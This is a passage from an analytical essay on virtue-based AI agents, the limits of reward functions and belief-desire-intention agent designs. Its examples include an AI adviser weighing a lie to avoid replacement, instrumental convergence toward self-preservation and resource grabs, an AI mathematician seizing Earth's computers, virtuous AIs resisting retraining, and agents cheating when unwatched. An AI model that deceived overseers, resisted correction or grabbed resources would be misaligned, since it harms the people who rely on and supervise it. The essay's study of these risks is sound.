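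He gives several reasons to prefer this attitude. One draws on Liam Kofi Bright's argument that scientists who cared only about maximising truth would predictably resort to fraud. If all scientists used propaganda and bribery to promote the theories they believed, the best-funded theory would win. If they instead only publish research, a mistaken theory has to survive other people's scrutiny. Another reason is that a means can displace the end it was meant to serve. A government that sets up a secret police to protect democracy, and pays it more whenever it reports finding a plotter, may end up with police who threaten democracy more than the plotters do.

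A consequentialist like Railton's could accept all this and follow the practice because it works. Grietzer replies that "the total amount of excellent philosophy" makes sense only to someone choosing what to do within philosophy. Anyone trying to maximise it across the universe would have to decide whether to fill other planets with copies of ancient Greece to get more Aristotles, and how much to discount the repeats. He thinks any answers would be arbitrary. That is plausible, but the consequentialist could leave such outcomes unranked and still compare the ones people face.

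### A decision rule for honesty

Honesty and kindness have no subject matter of their own, since people can do almost anything honestly or kindly. Grietzer treats them as practices anyway and proposes a decision rule for an agent that is committed to one. An agent committed to honesty rates how honest each possible action is, and estimates how much honesty its later actions will contain if it takes that action. It turns both into scores with upper limits, with a lower limit for the future, and picks the action with the highest total. (A fuller version would add a third score for other agents' honesty.)

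Suppose present honesty scores from 0 to 10 and future honesty from 0 to 3. A company is thinking of replacing an AI adviser, and a manager asks the adviser whether it made a serious mistake last month, which it did. If it lies, it expects to stay in use and give a million honest answers later. If it confesses bluntly, it expects to give only 25 more. If it admits the mistake but spends most of its answer on how it has fixed the problem, it expects to give 250. Let the future score be 3 × N/(N + 50), where N is the number of later honest answers. The score approaches 3 as N grows but never reaches it.

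| Answer | Present honesty | Future honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 1 | 3 (very nearly) | 4 |
| Blunt confession | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Softened admission | 8.5 | 2.5 | 11 |

The adviser gives the softened admission. An agent that maximised the number of its honest answers would lie, because a million is more than 250. Under Grietzer's rule, no number of later honest answers can justify the lie. Two future scores never differ by more than 3, so the agent can choose an action only if its present honesty is within 3 points of the most honest alternative.

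A cap would also help the shutdown robot for which obeying was worth 50 and each task 10. If all its tasks together could never be worth more than 49, it would obey however many there were, without needing lexical priority. Tiny risks wouldn't stop it from acting either, since a one-in-a-million chance of disobeying would lower its expected utility by only 0.00005. However, it would accept a 50% chance of disobeying, an expected loss of 25, for tasks worth 30, which lexical priority would rule out.

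One weakness of Grietzer's rule is that the cap applies to one action at a time, so a long deception can consist of many small ones. If the threat of replacement returns every month, and each month the adviser can gain slightly more than 2 points of future honesty by being 2 points less honest now, it will be less honest every time.

The rule also treats today differently from tomorrow. Suppose the manager will ask the question tomorrow, and the adviser can set up an automatic lie today. If setting it up scores 9 for honesty, the total is 12, because the lie now counts as one of the future answers, and the million honest ones outweigh it. By tomorrow the adviser will want to cancel the lie. Grietzer could reply that arranging to lie is already dishonest and should score 1. That seems right, but the rule then works only as well as the agent understands honesty.

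This agent can also be described as maximising expected utility, though Grietzer expects the function to look unnatural. His rule is a sum of two utility functions. An observer who rated honesty as the adviser does could fit a utility function to its past choices and predict new ones. If engineers built the adviser to calculate these totals, the function would also explain its choices. The adviser is distinctive in how much of its utility depends on the action it is taking now, and this emphasis shifts each day to that day's answers.

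### Instrumental convergence

Much of the interest in such agents comes from a worry about agents with ordinary goals. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, advanced AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same few intermediate goals, because these help with almost anything. The EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis* lists self-preservation, the preservation of one's goals, and the acquisition of resources. An AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on an island has no desire to live, but it can't finish the count if somebody switches it off. More cameras and computers would make the count more accurate, and after finishing, it could use still more to check the answer. Similar reasoning applies to an AI that wants to cure a disease. People who give a powerful AI a slightly wrong goal may therefore end up competing with it for control.

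The instrumental convergence thesis has exceptions. *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven AIs?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions an airline passenger who would rather fly somewhere else but doesn't try to take the controls, because she can't fly a plane. A commenter adds a superintelligent child who cares only about how much candy it eats in the next ten minutes, and so has no reason to conquer the world, which would take too long.

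*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can abandon a goal without violating instrumental rationality, because once it has abandoned the goal, it can no longer fail to take the means to it. Paul's coward, who dropped each end as soon as it became dangerous, was consistent in this way. The argument is convincing if rationality only requires agents to take the means to the ends they have. It is less reassuring about an agent that chooses by expected results. If engineers offer to give the sand counter a new goal, it will judge the offer by its present goal, predict that nobody would finish counting the sand if it accepted, and refuse.

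The LessWrong post discusses whether agents moved by virtues would escape the thesis. If someone tries to build an AI that maximises human flourishing and gets one that maximises something subtly different, it may well want to take over the world first. But if someone tries to build a loyal friend and gets an AI with a slightly warped idea of loyalty, taking over the world isn't obviously the best way to be that kind of friend. The AI might still plan a birthday party as efficiently as any maximiser, but only because a good friend would organise one.

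One commenter answers that power helps with virtue too. An AI that wanted to be an equal partner could gain great power and enforce equality on everyone. This would bring about equality, but it would hardly be treating people as equals. A third commenter makes a similar distinction with an abstract example, which a greenhouse can illustrate. If a machine's goal is for its temperature report to match the temperature, it can report 20 degrees and then heat the greenhouse until that is true. A machine that only reports what the thermometer shows has no reason to change the heating.

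In *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven agents?*, a later version of the same discussion, another commenter concludes that convergence still applies to such agents but may affect them less strongly. Grietzer's rule has roughly this effect, because an agent that follows it still gains from resources that would make it more honest in future, but never more than 3 points.

### An AI mathematician that wants the Earth

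Grietzer tests his theory on an AI mathematician that might want to turn the Earth into computers. If it promotes mathematics only mathematically, it will try to shape the future of the subject by producing excellent work, without bribing or threatening anyone. But human mathematicians also pick up pens, take the bus to the office and perhaps buy amphetamines, and it is unclear which of these count as doing mathematics. An AI working on a proof might open a programming tool, search for papers, and then take the planet apart for computing power. Grietzer thinks mathematics plausibly has natural boundaries that exclude the last step, but he admits the matter isn't simple.

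The boundaries look weaker in mathematics than in chess. Cheating spoils the game for a player who cares about its internal goods, but a proof is no less elegant if its author found it on stolen computers. An AI that cared only about mathematics would have no mathematical reason not to steal computers. Grietzer's cap reduces the incentive. If the AI can expect 250 more excellent results with the computers it has, and the formula for honest answers applies, its future score is already 2.5, and taking the whole planet can add at most 0.5. But if nothing counts against taking the planet, that gain is still reason enough to do it.

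Grietzer first discusses what he calls support practices, such as coaching, fundraising and therapy, which help other practices and have standards of their own. An AI could get its computers by convincing a funder that its work was good. In a similar example, he says someone who wants to be a great actor could first become President of the United States and then have famous directors offer her parts, or she could start in a regional theatre, act well, and attract better directors as she improves. The second route gives her less power over everything else, but it is a realistic way to become a great actor. He thinks routes of the second kind must usually be available for training to produce agents that promote x x-ingly.

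Support practices don't protect outsiders, though. As Grietzer points out, an AI marriage therapist on Mars might take the Earth apart to become a better therapist for one Martian couple. He therefore ultimately relies on virtues that apply to every activity, so that the AI must do its mathematics or its therapy kindly, honestly and respectfully. If destroying the Earth scores 0 for present kindness, its total is at most 3, so it loses to any option that scores above 3 for present kindness alone. This answer is consistent, but it relies on the AI's kindness to protect the Earth. The AI's love of mathematics adds very little protection, so a brilliant AI mathematician without kindness would be about as dangerous as before.

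The rule also suits corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it. An AI that wanted to maximise its corrigibility over its lifetime might seize power to stop anyone from making it less corrigible. An AI that followed Grietzer's rule would not do this, because overpowering people is very uncorrigible.

### Virtues as a target for training

The forum post *Aligning to Virtues* proposes training AIs to have virtues such as integrity, kindness and dutifulness, and compares this with three alternatives. AIs that pursue good results have an incentive to gain power over people who disagree with them. AIs that follow fixed rules are safer but inflexible, since something harmless for one AI to do may be very harmful if a million AIs do it. Obedient AIs will do terrible things for terrible users. Virtues are supposed to adapt to circumstances better than rules do. Somebody can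 follow a rule against lying and still mislead people, whereas an honest person tries to make sure that they understand. The post also claims that people agree more about which virtues a politician has than about whether the politician does good overall. (One commenter thinks that Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models already take this approach.)

Several commenters suspect that people agree about virtues only because the words are vague. A kind AI needs to know whom to be kind to, and a dutiful one could serve the best person in the world or the worst. Another commenter worries that virtues are easy to twist. People can call it justice to attack an opponent who has broken his word, and benevolence to rule foreigners who lack their virtues. The commenter thinks agents who pursue results have less reason to distort their view of a situation, because doing so leads to worse results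 by their own standards. That is true in principle, though people who pursue results also deceive themselves.

According to the post, one advantage of virtuous AIs is that they might keep their virtues when someone tries to retrain them to cause harm, so companies could let outsiders modify their models. But resisting changes to one's values is one of the convergent goals that make people afraid of AI. An AI that resists harmful retraining because it is sure of its own honesty may also resist retraining that would fix a flaw it can't see. The post acknowledges that virtues give AIs more leeway, which makes it harder to tell whether the training has worked. One critic would rather rely, for now, on corrigible AIs and tight control over what they can do.

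Another critic argues that anyone who could reliably train an AI to be virtuous could probably train it to care about humanity in the right way, and then wouldn't need the virtues. Someone replies that people have some idea how to raise virtuous children, while it isn't clear how to raise a good consequentialist. The first critic answers that children are born with a lot of helpful mental machinery that an AI lacks.

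A commenter in the LessWrong discussion objects on more theoretical grounds that a virtue is a policy, or a way of behaving across many situations, and that some other motive has to produce it. Maximising is a general method for turning intelligence into action, because an agent can predict the results of each option and pick the best. The commenter has looked for an equally general method for virtue and hasn't found one. A programmer could avoid instrumental convergence by writing separate code for every situation a loyal friend might face, but the work would grow with the number of situations. Another commenter replies that a virtuous agent uses its intelligence to work out what loyalty requires in each case, which is the role Aristotle gave to practical wisdom.

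Grietzer's rule partly meets the objection, because it is a general method that can use any amount of intelligence to estimate its two scores. But it still needs a way to rate the honesty of unfamiliar actions. He suggests that a language model could act as the judge during training, and that the trained model could then become the basis of a new judge if human experts found that it understood honesty better than the first. Whether this works depends on how well the first judge's ratings generalize to situations nobody has checked.

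Virtuous AIs could also lose to AIs that do whatever it takes to get results. Suppose that AIs meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and half of them cooperate. The cooperators average 1.5 (3 or 0, depending on the partner) and the rest average 3 (5 or 1). If the cooperators can recognise one another and deal only among themselves, they get 3 each and the others get 1. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether AIs can check each other's honesty. One commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* hopes that research into AIs' internal workings will make this possible. Grietzer allows that the most effective engineering manager may be a ruthless one, but thinks that a nice manager can keep getting better without becoming less nice. That would make virtuous AIs useful, but it wouldn't guarantee that they outcompete ruthless ones.

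One reader, commenting on The Gradient's Substack page, doubts that human virtues suit machines at all. If machines optimise by nature, the reader argues, Grietzer's formula reduces to "optimize optimization optimally", and if they have some other excellence of their own, he hasn't said what it is. The reader also complains that Grietzer objects to imposing outside standards on a practice but is willing to impose human standards on machines. MacIntyre's chess pupil may offer an answer, because she too starts with someone else's standards and a bribe of candy, and may still come to love the game. Training an AI with rewards is a little like giving it candy. If it never comes to care about anything else, it will cheat whenever it expects to get away with it, though while people are watching it may play just as honestly as an AI that loves the game.

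## What a reward function can and cannot express

MacIntyre's chess pupil earned candy for playing and more candy for winning. Engineers who train an AI by reinforcement learning choose similar rewards, and they usually assume that some choice of rewards will capture what they want the AI to do. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, stated this assumption as the reward hypothesis. The hypothesis is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, which an agent receives over time.

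Testing the hypothesis requires deciding what a reward may depend on. In the standard set-up, an agent in some state takes an action and moves to another state, perhaps partly by chance. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A Markov reward is a score that depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. Rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … usually add up to r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The utility function that ruled out lying on each day as it arrived amounts to a Markov reward of −1 per lie with γ = 1/3.

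### A reward for following a given policy

The reward hypothesis is trivially true when the goal is to follow a particular policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out that the designer can give a reward of +1 for every step that agrees with the policy and −1 for every step that doesn't. This works for any policy, whether or not the behavior is useful.

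Like the utility function that gave 1 to the actual history, this reward is useless to anyone who doesn't already know what the agent should do. A designer could train a chess program with it only by knowing the right move in every position, whereas a reward for winning lets the program discover good moves. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) give a similar reason for their reluctance to define goals as behaviour, which is that it would leave an intelligent agent little to work out.

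### Sweeping everywhere or mopping everywhere

The hypothesis is harder to satisfy when a designer would accept any of several policies. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are tasks of this kind that no Markov reward can express. In their smallest example, an agent with two states and two actions must take a different action in each state. A Markov reward also cannot express the opposite task, in which the agent must take the same action in both states.

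Suppose a cleaning robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall, and either sweeps or mops each time. Its owner doesn't mind which, as long as it does the same in both rooms. If a reward function makes both sweeping everywhere and mopping everywhere optimal, then either action is optimal in each room. Sweeping the kitchen and mopping the hall, or the reverse, is therefore optimal too.

Even if the two acceptable policies, sweeping everywhere and mopping everywhere, are allowed to score differently, no reward function can make both beat the mixed policies. Sweeping everywhere beats sweeping the kitchen and mopping the hall only if sweeping the hall has a higher reward than mopping it. Mopping everywhere beats mopping the kitchen and sweeping the hall only if mopping the hall has the higher reward. Allowing unequal scores does let a reward function express some other tasks. Suppose the owner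 objects only to mopping both rooms. Any reward function that scores the other three policies equally gives mopping both rooms the same score. But a reward of 1 for sweeping a room and 0 for mopping it gives the three acceptable policies 2, 1 and 1 per round, and mopping both rooms 0.

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in a post also called *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe a robot that must go all the way round a grid in either direction. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which a Markov reward cannot take into account.

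Such tasks are not rare. Abel, Dabney and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every condition they tried, no reward could express some of the sets. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. (In a later summary, Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, state that every finite environment has an inexpressible task. That is too strong, since with a single state a reward can favour any set of actions.)

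The 2021 paper also gives an efficient method for finding a suitable reward when one exists. The method calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action, and looks for rewards under which the acceptable policies score higher. But even when a task can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in both. A designer who doesn't know where the robot will work may therefore be unable to choose the right reward.

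### The axiom about delay

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences between histories, and between gambles over them, rather than between policies. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, each history has a utility, and the designer can set the reward for each step equal to the change in utility it produces. If the history so far has a utility of 5 and the next step brings it to 7, the reward for that step is 2. So the reward hypothesis holds for anyone whose preferences satisfy the four axioms, provided the reward may depend on the whole history so far.

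For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues prove that the four axioms and one more are both necessary and sufficient. They call the fifth axiom temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step in front of two futures multiply the difference between them by a fixed factor, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. The utility of a step t followed by a history h is then

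u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Suppose someone has to wait for a bus before going to either a concert worth 10 or a film worth 4. The wait is worth −1 and halves the value of whatever follows. The concert after the wait is worth −1 + 5 = 4, and the film after the wait is worth −1 + 2 = 1, so the wait cuts the difference from 6 to 3. By the axiom, it must also halve the difference between any other two futures. If the wait multiplied later values by 1 instead of one half, it would still be worth −1, but delay wouldn't matter in itself. If a coin toss then decided between the concert and the film, she wouldn't care whether she had to wait only before the concert or only before the film, because the possible values would be 9 and 4 or 10 and 3, which both average 6.5.

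The robot owner's preferences violate this axiom. The owner prefers the hall swept if the kitchen was swept first, but mopped if the kitchen was mopped first. Multiplying a difference by a factor between 0 and 1 can shrink or remove it, but can't reverse it.

Another of the 2021 examples, an agent that should take a certain action in a state it never reaches, violates an assumption that Bowling and colleagues make before they reach the axioms. They assume that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories with the same probabilities, so what an agent would have done in other situations doesn't matter. This seems sensible for a cleaning robot, but it also implies that being someone who would refuse a bribe has no value if nobody ever offers one.

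### When an agent needs a multiplier

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had reached a similar result a year earlier using an axiom called memorylessness. It says that the past never changes which of two futures an agent prefers. If preferences satisfy this and the usual four axioms, they can be represented with two numbers at each step, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything after it. Unlike the factor in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the multiplier can be greater than 1.

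For example, suppose a singing lesson is worth −2 to a singer but doubles the value of what she does next. A recital is normally worth 3 to her and a walk 1. With the lesson first, the total is −2 + 6 = 4 for the recital and −2 + 2 = 0 for the walk, so the lesson is worth taking before a recital but not before a walk. If rewards were simply added together, the lesson would change both totals by the same amount.

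A stronger axiom, additivity, makes every multiplier equal to 1, so the rewards are simply added up. Under an even stronger axiom, only the first and last states matter. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh think this last axiom suits chess and tennis, where only winning counts, but not figure skating or gymnastics, where judges score the whole performance.

### Giving the agent a memory

The usual reply to the impossibility results is to add information to the state. If the state records what the robot did in the last room, its owner can give 1 for doing the same again and 0 for switching, so the mixed policies earn less. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it and hasn't had it yet. A reward for keeping promises also requires a record of the past, because handing over ten dollars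 keeps a promise only if the agent made one.

A reward machine stores these records compactly as a set of stages, with rules for moving between them when certain events occur. The reward depends on the stage. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a miner finds equipment, then either gold or platinum, and then reaches a market, where gold earns 1 and platinum 1.1. The market is the same place in both cases, but the machine is at a different stage. Adding the stage to what the agent observes makes the reward Markov again. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) still uses this technique.

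Remembering the past can require many more states. Recording whether each of 20 promises is still outstanding multiplies the number of states by 2²⁰, or about a million. Bowling and colleagues concede that a reward based on changes in utility may require a complete memory of the past, which no real agent has. The 2019 paper therefore describes algorithms that learn from experience which facts to record. Still, the reply works in principle against any objection that depends only on the past, though it doesn't help with aims that break one of the original four axioms.

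### Aims that break the other axioms

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan accept the theorem but ask whether goals have to obey its axioms. Completeness rules out incomparable values, and independence rules out the Allais preferences and other attitudes to risk. They recommend treating reward as one language for goals among several. Bowling and colleagues had discussed a related worry, that people often behave irrationally, and answered that what someone does in pursuit of a goal is separate from how she would state the goal. That answer covers people who make mistakes, but not people who still have the Allais preferences, or still can't rank two careers, after thinking it over.

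Some preferences about risk cannot be captured by a reward function, even if the agent remembers everything. In an example that Bowling and colleagues discuss, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. Suppose it values a prospect at the average total minus three times the variance, which measures how spread out the totals are. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, valued at 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of what it received always gives a total of 1, valued at 1. Because the best choice depends on the past, Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and recommend a richer state, one that records more of the past. With that state, a reward for choosing the opposite produces the right choice. But the agent's preferences also violate independence, since it prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1 but prefers a certain 1 to an even chance of 1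 or 2. No reward that it maximises on average can therefore rank all these prospects correctly, however much it remembers.

Limits on risk are similarly hard to express with a reward function. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) considers an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a budget. Suppose foraging carries a 2% risk, resting carries none and the budget is 1%. Resting is then better than foraging, which exceeds the budget, but tossing a coin to choose between them is better than resting, because it brings in some food at an average risk of exactly 1%. If options are ranked by a single expected reward, a coin toss can never beat both of the options it mixes. The budget rule is strange, though, because once the coin has come down for foraging, the animal faces the full 2% risk, which the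 same rule would forbid.

Hamidi and Deacon concede that having several drives, such as hunger and thirst, isn't a problem for the reward hypothesis, because a designer can combine them into one number. They also argue that evolution violates completeness, since organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, have no common ranking. This is less convincing as an objection to rewards for agents, because a grasshopper never has to choose between being a grasshopper and being grass, though it may show that evolution has no overall objective.

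### More than one reward

If an agent ranks every option that carries any chance of disaster below every safe one, its preferences violate continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) proves that such an agent needs a reward with two parts, one ranked above the other. This gives safety the lexical priority that Benavoli and colleagues wanted for shutdown. Independence still holds, so the agent never needs to randomize its actions, and under a mild condition on discounting one policy is best from every starting state. If the designer sets a limit on risk instead, the agent may need to randomize, and the best policy may depend on the starting state.

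Shakerinava and colleagues add that a single number may still be enough in a known, fixed environment. Suppose any two policies have either the same risk of disaster or risks at least 1 percentage point apart, and their other rewards never differ by more than 10. Then a penalty of 1,001 for a disaster leads to the same choices as giving strict priority to avoiding one. In a new environment where the risks can differ by only 0.1 percentage points, that penalty is too small to guarantee the same choices. A single number that fits the agent's choices in the first environment may therefore not predict them in the second.

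Several rewards can also express the cleaning task without any memory, as Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) implies. If the robot scores 1 for sweeping the kitchen and 1 for mopping the hall, the two acceptable policies each score exactly 1 per round, while the mixed ones score 2 and 0. Two rewards, one requiring this score to average at least 1 and the other capping the average at 1, therefore pick out the right pair. Miura proves that some set of rewards can do this for any collection of deterministic policies. The restriction to deterministic policies matters because a robot that tosses a coin in each room also averages 1.

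### Comparing ways to state an objective

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective, in all 289 ordered pairs. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The policies may be random but can't depend on the past. Some of their results concern the following alternatives to an ordinary Markov reward:

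| Way of stating the objective | Example | Compared with a Markov reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Pay for coffee only if someone asked for it | Strictly more expressive |
| Any score for each whole history | Judge a skating routine as a whole | Strictly more expressive |
| Any function of the expected total | Succeed at least half the time, with no credit for more | Strictly more expressive |
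| Long-run average reward | Keep the floors clean in the long run | Neither can express everything the other can |
| Temporal logic | Eventually check the door | Neither can express everything the other can |

Temporal logic states objectives with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". If the objective is to check a door eventually, a robot with a one-in-a-million chance of checking it each minute is certain to succeed, while a robot that never checks it fails. A discounted Markov reward must give these two robots almost the same value, because a tiny change in a policy can only make a tiny change in its expected total reward. But a temporal logic formula is either true or false of a history, so where nothing happens by chance, it can sort policies into successes and failures but can't rank three of them as good, better and best. A long-run average reward can also separate the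 two robots, but it ignores the start. If one robot breaks a vase in its first hour and then behaves exactly like another, their averages are the same.

These alternatives can't all be ranked from least to most expressive either. A score for each whole history can't express the aim of succeeding at least half the time. Successful histories must score higher to make success attractive, but then a 90% chance of success has a higher expected score than a 50% chance, even though both meet the aim. Even assigning an arbitrary number to each policy can't express every aim, since numbers can't represent some lexical priorities between several expected rewards.

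Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive options in general. Markov rewards are popular partly because efficient algorithms exist for them, and a designer may reasonably accept a slightly wrong reward in order to use those algorithms. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes abandoning reward functions altogether, arguing that maximising reward makes an agent's plans hard to interpret and hard to reuse in other tasks. This objection is more about engineering than expressiveness. In a large video game, a reward for finishing might express the aim perfectly but give the agent little help in finding a way to finish.

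### What the theorems leave open about motives

Abel and Ho compare a reward function to a sentence, whose form is separate from its meaning. On their account, the meaning of a reward function is the ranking of policies it produces, and a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Two different functions can have the same meaning, as an active sentence and its passive version do. Their example is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also rewards herself for beating the previous day's time. If she adds a matching penalty for getting slower, her best policy is the same as it was before the extra reward. Without the penalty, she earns the most reward by repeatedly getting faster and slipping back.

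Abel and Ho speculate that any account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as a preference relation. Even if that is true, the preference relation won't explain why an agent acts. The same training plan can be best for a runner who enjoys improving and for one who cares only about the race. The impossibility results also don't show that an agent has special motives. The robot's owner may want it to do the same thing in both rooms simply because changing tools is noisy.

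A richer state can include more of what matters to an agent, such as its promises and past acts. It could even include the agent's reasons if the designer had some way to observe them, since Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to see more than the agent does. The designer could then reward honest payment and give nothing to the gangster who pays because of the camera. But she would first have to know what honest payment involves, as with the utility functions that included his reasons.

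The theorems also concern the policies that are optimal under a reward, not those an agent learns. Abel, Dabney and colleagues set aside the effect of rewards on learning in their proofs, and as Levine noted, trained agents often don't adopt the reward as their aim. A robot trained to repeat its last action might come to care about the reward, about consistency or about avoiding the effort of changing tools. It would behave the same way during training in each case. If its owner later fits a tool that can both sweep and mop, a robot that only disliked changing tools may start to mix sweeping and mopping. The owner couldn't have predicted this from the reward function alone.

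## Artificial agents built with separate goals, norms and commitments

The cleaning robot's owner had to express everything through rewards. Other designers store an agent's beliefs, aims, plans and duties separately, so the program can look up each of them when it acts. Reading the code of these agents can settle some questions about their motives. If a program looks up its obligations before it chooses an action, those obligations are part of the explanation of the choice, even if a utility function would fit the choice equally well.

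### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The best-known design of this kind is the belief-desire-intention architecture, which draws on Bratman's view that intentions are more than a mixture of beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, illustrate the need for intentions with a system for sequencing planes to land, which was then on trial at Sydney airport. Under standard decision theory, the system would recalculate the whole sequence whenever the wind changed, and the wind might change again before it finished. An ordinary computer program would carry out its first sequence whatever happened. Their scheduling agent stores the course of action it last chose as its intention, and keeps to that sequence until all the planes have landed or it no longer believes that the next one can arrive on time.

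The program runs in a loop. Suppose a delivery robot has just promised a customer a parcel by noon. One cycle goes like this:

1. The robot reads its queue of new events, finds the order, and lists the plans that could fulfil it, such as taking the main road or cutting through the park.
2. It deliberates and selects the main road.
3. It adds this plan to its intentions.
4. It carries out one action, driving to the first corner.
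5. It adds anything that has happened in the meantime to the queue, such as a report that roadworks have closed the main road.
6. It drops any desires and intentions that it has fulfilled, and then any that have become impossible, including the plan to take the main road.

The robot can choose the park on the next cycle. How easily it gives up a plan depends on the kind of commitment its designers chose. A blindly committed robot rejects any new belief that conflicts with its plan, so it keeps heading for the roadworks. A single-minded robot gives up the plan when a new belief conflicts with it, and an open-minded one also gives it up when its desires change, for example when a more urgent order arrives.

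The belief-desire-intention design has much in common with expected utility theory. Rao and Georgeff derive it from a decision tree, a diagram of an agent's possible choices and their uncertain results. The probabilities become beliefs, the payoffs become desires, and the best path through the tree becomes the intention. They then replace the numbers with a yes or no, for cases where nobody has good estimates. The design's main additions to decision theory are a memory of what the agent has decided and rules for when to decide again.

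### Adding obligations

Suppose the robot comes across an injured person on the way. For situations like this, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, add a fourth component to agents, so that they have beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component contains if-then rules. The agent starts with what it observes and draws all the conclusions it can from its belief rules. It then applies one rule from the next component, returns to its belief rules to work out the consequences, and continues until no more rules apply. It skips any rule whose conclusion contradicts something it has already accepted, so earlier components override later ones.

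The four components can be ordered in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that start with beliefs, because an agent whose desires override its beliefs engages in wishful thinking. If it wanted a long vacation, it would conclude that it was going on one even though it couldn't get time off work.

Suppose that the robot intends to deliver the parcel by noon, has an obligation to help injured people, and wants to go back to its charger, but has time for only one of these. The six orders then give the following results, where the letters stand for the four components:

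| Order | What the robot does | What it does if that is no longer called for |
|---|---|---|
| BIOD | Delivers the parcel | Helps (the customer has cancelled) |
| BIDO | Delivers the parcel | Recharges (the customer has cancelled) |
| BOID | Helps | Delivers the parcel (an ambulance has come) |
| BODI | Helps | Recharges (an ambulance has come) |
| BDIO | Recharges | Delivers the parcel (the battery is full) |
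| BDOI | Recharges | Helps (the battery is full) |

Broersen and colleagues call agents "social" if their obligations override their desires, and "selfish" if it is the other way round. Agents whose intentions override both are "simple-minded", or stable. The BIOD robot is both social and stable, and it drives past the injured person because it already had a plan. They tested similar conflicts in a prototype. In one, an agent intends to go to a conference, has an expensive plane ticket, ought not to spend too much and wants a good hotel. The BIOD agent ends up in a cheap hotel and the BIDO agent in a better one.

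A utility function can fit each row of the table. For the BIOD robot, delivering could be worth 3, helping 2 and recharging 1. Separate components make the effects of a change easier to predict, since an engineer who deletes the obligation to help knows which of these robots will act differently. But a fixed order is crude, because a robot whose obligations always override its intentions will abandon a delivery of urgent medicine to avoid parking on the grass.

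The order of the letters also can't resolve conflicts within a component. The robot's promise to the customer is arguably an obligation, as is helping. Designers can rank the individual rules, or they can have the agent work out several complete sets of conclusions and select one. Broersen and colleagues list some ways to select, including at random, and admit that all of them have drawbacks. One clear advantage of working out complete sets is that the agent can consider obligations its choice would create. If the robot stops to help, it acquires a new obligation to tell the customer that the parcel will be late. If it has no way to contact the customer, that might affect whether it should give up on delivering by noon.

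Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, object that belief-desire-intention designs treat desires and intentions as independent and fixed in advance. They derive both from ranked lists of outcomes. For example, Alice's first choice on Saturdays is to visit John, her second is to visit her parents, and her third is to watch a movie at home. All three are desires because she finds them all acceptable, and visiting John is her goal because it ranks first. If she knows that John is away, she intends to visit her parents, the best option her beliefs don't rule out. If John is serving a sentence at home and the law forbids visits, visiting her parents is what they call her social intention, the best option that is both possible and permitted.

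This is close to an ordinary preference ordering with norms as a filter, and Governatori and colleagues prove that a computer can work out the results efficiently. But intentions of this kind don't commit an agent to a plan, as Bratman's do. If John comes home while Alice is driving to her parents' house, the best available option changes at once, and her ranking gives her no reason to keep going.

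### Rescue robots that depart from their orders

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, tested what each kind of motive contributes. By moral rebellion they mean departing from a task that a user has assigned when there is a moral justification for it. In their simulation, a user sends a rescue vehicle to fetch a particular victim and bring the victim to a safe haven. On the way, the vehicle may come across other victims, as well as hazard zones that a norm tells it not to enter. They compared five agents:

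- The amoral agent goes straight for the assigned victim and ignores both the norm and the other victims.
- The utilitarian agent also picks up other victims if this raises its score, and treats hazards only as a cost.
- The deontic agent goes only for the assigned victim but avoids hazards.
- The combined agent picks up other victims and avoids hazards.
- The dutiful agent is like the combined agent, but makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

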